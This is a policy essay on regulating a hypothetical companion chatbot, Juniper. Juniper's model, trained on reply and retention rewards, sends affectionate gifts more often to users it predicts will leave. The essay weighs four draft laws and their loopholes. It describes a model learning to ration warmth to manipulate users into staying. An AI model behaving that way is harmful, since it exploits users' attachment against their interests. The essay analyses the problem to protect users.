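Juniper is a hypothetical companion app. It is free and sends each user two unprompted messages a day at times a model chooses. Most are small talk, but some contain a gift, such as a poem about the user's dog or a voice note in which the companion says how much it has missed them. The developers reward the model when a user replies within the hour and when the user is still active a week later.

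The model has learned to send gifts where they bring people back, at rates nobody at Juniper chose. It includes a gift in 5% of messages to users who seem certain to stay and in 20% of messages to users who seem about to leave. If four-fifths of users are in the first group, 8% of all messages contain a gift, which is about five gifts per user each month.

A legislator could try to stop this in at least four ways.

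### Banning unpredictable rewards

The first draft copies California's clause and forbids rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions. It clearly covers Juniper's gifts. Enforcing it would require only a log of when the gifts arrived, which a few hundred volunteers could supply from their phones.

But the rule also covers nearly everything else a chatbot does well. Suppose a user asks Juniper for jokes and finds one in three funny. Laughter is a reward, and it arrives after an inconsistent number of requests. Removing the randomness from Juniper's word choice might not fix this, because its jokes about cats might still be funnier than its jokes about tax. A maths tutor that praises correct answers would have the same problem, since a student who gets 70% of questions right receives praise at irregular intervals. To comply with the rule's literal wording,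 the tutor would have to praise answers on a fixed schedule, such as every third one, whether or not they were correct.

California's bill required only "reasonable steps", and a sensible judge would not have read that as a ban on jokes. But companies have to decide what to build before a court rules, and the possible damages were large. If Juniper had 100,000 users in California, it would send them about 480,000 gifts a month. At $1,000 per violation, damages for one month would be about $480 million if a court counted each gift separately and every user could show an injury.

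Juniper could also comply in ways that don't help users. It could deliver a gift every evening at eight, or after every tenth message, but the contest that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues won suggests that a regular pattern can keep people engaged as well as a random one. It could also praise users in every reply, which is predictable, but the evidence that constant praise harms chatbot users is stronger than the evidence that intermittent warmth does. A ban on unpredictable rewards could therefore push companies towards the better documented hazard.

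The second half of California's clause, a ban on encouraging engagement, would have stopped some of this. But it would also have covered a language app that reminds people to practise, or a chatbot that asks a confused user whether they want another example.

A narrower rule works well for purchases of random items, because the reward and the payment are both easy to identify. A legislator can ban the sale of such items to minors without affecting anything else the chatbot says.

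### Publishing the odds

The second draft requires Juniper to tell users the chance of a gift. This catches companies that hide or lie about their odds, and it wrongly catches very little if it applies only to gifts. Companies could not comply if it also covered ordinary replies, because an answer has no fixed chance of being good.

Checking the figure is cheap. To estimate a rate of about 8% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, an inspector needs a random sample of

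n = 1.96² × 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,800 messages.

But "8% of messages contain a gift" is accurate only as an average and is wrong for both groups of users. Juniper could also publish 60% by counting any message with a heart in it as a gift, which would mislead users in the same way as giving loot box odds for a whole category of items. Publishing 5% to one group and 20% to the other would be more accurate, but only until next week's update changed both numbers.

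Even perfectly accurate odds might not change much, since users of Juniper probably don't care whether the figure is 8% or 12%. They might care about a different fact, which Juniper could disclose: "You are more likely to get a gift when we think you are about to leave." This explains why users get gifts rather than how often, and it stays true when the percentages change. Nobody appears to have tested such a notice on users of a companion app, though a company could do so within a month.

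### Forbidding adaptive odds

The third draft forbids operators from varying a reward based on whether they expect the user to leave, return or pay, if doing so prolongs use. This addresses the problem with Juniper without restricting jokes or praise. British gambling rules already prohibit casinos from changing the odds during play.

The draft needs exceptions. If a user mentions self-harm and then falls silent, Juniper should be able to check on them, even though silence is also a sign of leaving. Users should be able to ask for reminders. A newspaper that offers half price to a subscriber who is cancelling also responds to a predicted departure, but the customer can see the price and judge whether it is a good deal.

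A legislator also has to decide whether the rule should depend on purpose or effect. If it covers only odds "aimed at" prolonging use, Juniper's managers can truthfully say they never aimed at that. A rule that covers any effect on use would ban a gift that people like and come back for. A better test is whether the system would have sent the gift at the same moment if the timing had no effect on later use. An auditor with access to the company's systems can estimate this by replaying old decisions or retraining the model, as with Magpie's feed.

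Juniper has two obvious ways to get around this draft. It could delete its departure score and send gifts according to the user's "mood", which the model infers from shorter messages and longer gaps between visits. The departure score relies on the same signs, so the rule has to cover data that stands in for the prediction. Juniper could also test thirty schedules and use the one with the best retention for everybody. The draft would allow this because the schedule would not adapt to individual users, no matter how many of them regretted the time they spent.

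### A duty based on measured harm

The fourth draft requires Juniper to measure whether its design increases regretted use, failed attempts to stop or lost sleep, and to change the design if it does. The draft does not mention rewards and applies however the product keeps people using it, so it covers the thirty-schedule method, the gift at eight o'clock and the constant praise.

DSA Observatory (2026) proposes a related duty, which would widen EU consumer law's standard of professional diligence so that exploiting a "digital asymmetry", or a user's digital vulnerability, counted as a breach. This would not require a company to run experiments, but it would give regulators broad grounds to act when a company's own data showed harm.

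The obvious weakness is that Juniper would run the test itself. Suppose its gifts raise the share of users who regret their use from 20% to 23%. With 500 users in each group, an experiment would miss this increase about four times in five, and Juniper could announce that it had found no significant harm. Juniper would need about 2,900 users per group to detect the increase four times in five.

A legislator can remove the incentive to run small tests by requiring companies to show that any harm is small, rather than only that a test found none. Juniper would have to show with 95% confidence that regret had risen by less than, say, two percentage points. With 500 users per group, the margin of error is about five points, so a small test would nearly always fail. The rule would also be hard on companies whose messages did no harm, since they would need about 3,100 users per group for an even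 chance of passing and about twice that to pass four times in five. A start-up with 2,000 customers could not run a test that large, so the duty should apply only to companies above a certain size.

The other difficulty is setting a threshold, because no research shows whether two points of extra regret is too many, and any figure would be a political choice. The process is also slow. The TikTok case took two years to reach a preliminary finding, long enough for Juniper to release a hundred weekly updates.

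| Draft | What it catches at Juniper | What it wrongly catches | Evidence needed | Easiest way round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban unpredictable rewards | Every surprise gift | Jokes, a tutor's praise, most good answers | A log of when gifts arrive | A gift at a fixed hour, or constant praise |
| Publish the odds | Hidden or false odds | Little, if limited to gifts | A random sample of about 2,800 messages | An average, or a loose definition of a gift |
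| Forbid adaptive odds | Extra gifts for users about to leave | Welfare checks and discounts, without exceptions | Replayed decisions or a retrained model | One schedule for everyone, chosen for retention |
| Duty based on harm | Any design that increases regretted use | Harmless apps too small to prove it | A large randomised experiment | A small test or a lenient survey |

The ban on adaptive odds is the best place to start, because it prohibits something specific that few honest products need. Large services should also have a duty based on harm, since they have enough users to run the experiments and can afford them. The notice about the reason for a gift is worth adding because it costs almost nothing. A ban on unpredictable rewards should apply only to rewards that users pay for.

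### No purchase, no fixed odds, no prize and no final version

Rules for loot boxes assume that a customer pays for a chance at a known prize in a product that stays the same for a while. None of this is true of Juniper, so the wording has to do without it. Here is one attempt:

> An operator may not use a prediction of whether a user will leave, return or pay, or data that serves the same purpose, to decide when or how often the user receives a reward. A reward is any content, message or change of tone that the operator, or a system it has trained, selects because it makes people stay, return or pay.

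The text does not mention money, so it covers free products, as Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act does.

The rule also does not refer to stated odds. An enforcer asks which information affects when the reward arrives, and that question has an answer even if the odds differ for every user and change every week.

The definition of a reward is the riskiest part of the draft rule. A chatbot's reward might be a slightly kinder sentence rather than a prize from a list, as in a loot box, so the draft defines rewards by why the system selects them. If Juniper trains its model on return visits and the model becomes warmer when people are about to leave, warmth is a reward, whatever the company calls it. The drawback is that nobody can recognise a violation from a single message, so the rule would be useless in a small claims court and needs a regulator with access to training records. An actual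 statute would also need the exceptions for welfare checks, requested reminders and open price offers.

Constant updates make testing difficult. If Juniper releases a new model every week and each test takes four weeks, testing a year's updates would take 208 weeks. A permanent comparison group avoids this problem. Juniper could randomly choose 1% of its users and give them gifts at a rate and time unrelated to their behaviour, however often the main model changed. With a million users, this group would have 10,000 people, and an auditor could compare their regret and use with everyone else's each month. If the gap widened after an update, the auditor would know which update to examine. The auditor would also have to check that Juniper chose the group at random and did not neglect it.

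### Free expression

EFF argued that California's clause would face strict scrutiny, under which a restriction on speech must serve a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. EFF doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify stopping all users, especially adults, from "experiencing chatbots in this way".

The objection is strong against the clause as California wrote it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that a restriction is content-based if officials have to examine a message to decide whether someone has broken the law. Officials would have to examine a chatbot's message to tell whether "I miss you" is a reward. There is also little evidence that chatbots ration affection, so a state would struggle to show a compelling need to prevent it.

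A ban on adaptive odds has a better chance of surviving a court challenge. It leaves Juniper free to say anything to anyone, including "I miss you", but restricts using one kind of prediction to decide when to say it. A court might treat the ban as content-neutral, and the state would then need only a significant interest and a narrowly drawn rule. But the draft's definition of a reward refers to messages and changes of tone, so a company could still argue that the ban depends on content because officials have to read the messages to apply it. The notice would be easier to defend, since courts usually review compelled commercial disclosures much less strictly. It is harder to predict how a court would treat a duty based on harm, because that duty could force a company to change what its chatbot says.

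### Innovation

The trade association TechNet and its allies objected that California's SB 243 would cover general-purpose chatbots, and asked whether a practice job interview would meet a user's "social needs". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that people also form intense attachments to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, while a practice interview is not normally a core relationship. The committee was right to include general chatbots, because a rule that applied only to apps sold as companions would miss a general assistant that learned the same behaviour. A company could also avoid such a rule by changing its marketing.

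Overbroad rules can still do damage. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed another 2025 bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He argued that the restrictions were so broad that they might lead to a total ban for minors. A ban on unpredictable rewards raises the same concern, because no developer can promise that every reply will be equally good.

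Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026) quotes two European trade bodies that said the Digital Fairness Act would be "game over" for the region's games industry. They object to rules on loot boxes, virtual currencies, pay-to-win items and retention features all together, so it is hard to tell how much any one rule would cost. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns more moderately against losing the benefits of engaging features. Apple, Snapchat, Tencent and TikTok were among the companies that supported or contributed to the report, though its authors say the views are their own.

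The four drafts would cost companies very different amounts to follow. Juniper could obey a ban on adaptive odds by removing some inputs from its model and no longer rewarding the model for return visits. It would lose the users who had stayed only because of the timing of its gifts, which is the purpose of the rule. The large experiments are a burden, which is a good reason to exempt small companies from them. But a small company can have many users, so the exemption should depend on the number of users, not on staff or revenue.

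### User choice and the off switch

Some adults like surprises, and a law that forbade Juniper to send them a poem at an unexpected moment would take away something they wanted. Under the ban on adaptive odds, they could still get poems at random, as long as Juniper didn't save the poems for days when they seemed to be losing interest.

An off switch lets people who enjoy a feature keep it, but Domínguez de Olazábal objects that it leaves users to protect themselves from practices that companies deliberately design and test, and compares it to cookie banners, which people click away without reading. The Commission considered switching off attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in.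 That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, so it doesn't show what most Europeans want.

The default setting could matter more than whether there is a switch. Suppose only 5% of Juniper's users ever change a setting. The other 95% will then keep adaptive gifts on or off, whichever is the default. The people who most need the switch may also be the least likely to use it, because someone who has failed three times to log off is unlikely to go looking through the settings. The Commission raised a similar concern about TikTok's screen-time tools, which it said users could easily dismiss.

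An off-by-default setting has its own weakness, because Juniper could ask the user every day whether they would like more surprises. The proposed blacklist should help, since it covers repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. A default that minors can change themselves is weak protection against a companion that asks them to change it.

An off switch is harder to build for a learned behaviour than for autoplay, a separate feature that a programmer can disable without affecting the rest of the app. Juniper's tendency to be warmest to people who are about to leave is spread through the same model that writes its small talk. If the switch only stopped the notifications, the companion could still save its warmest replies for users who were about to leave. To stop the behaviour itself, Juniper would have to run a second model, trained without reward for return visits, and send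 users to it when they flipped the switch. A regulator who requires an off switch should therefore specify which behaviour has to stop, and check that it does by comparing conversations with the switch on and off.
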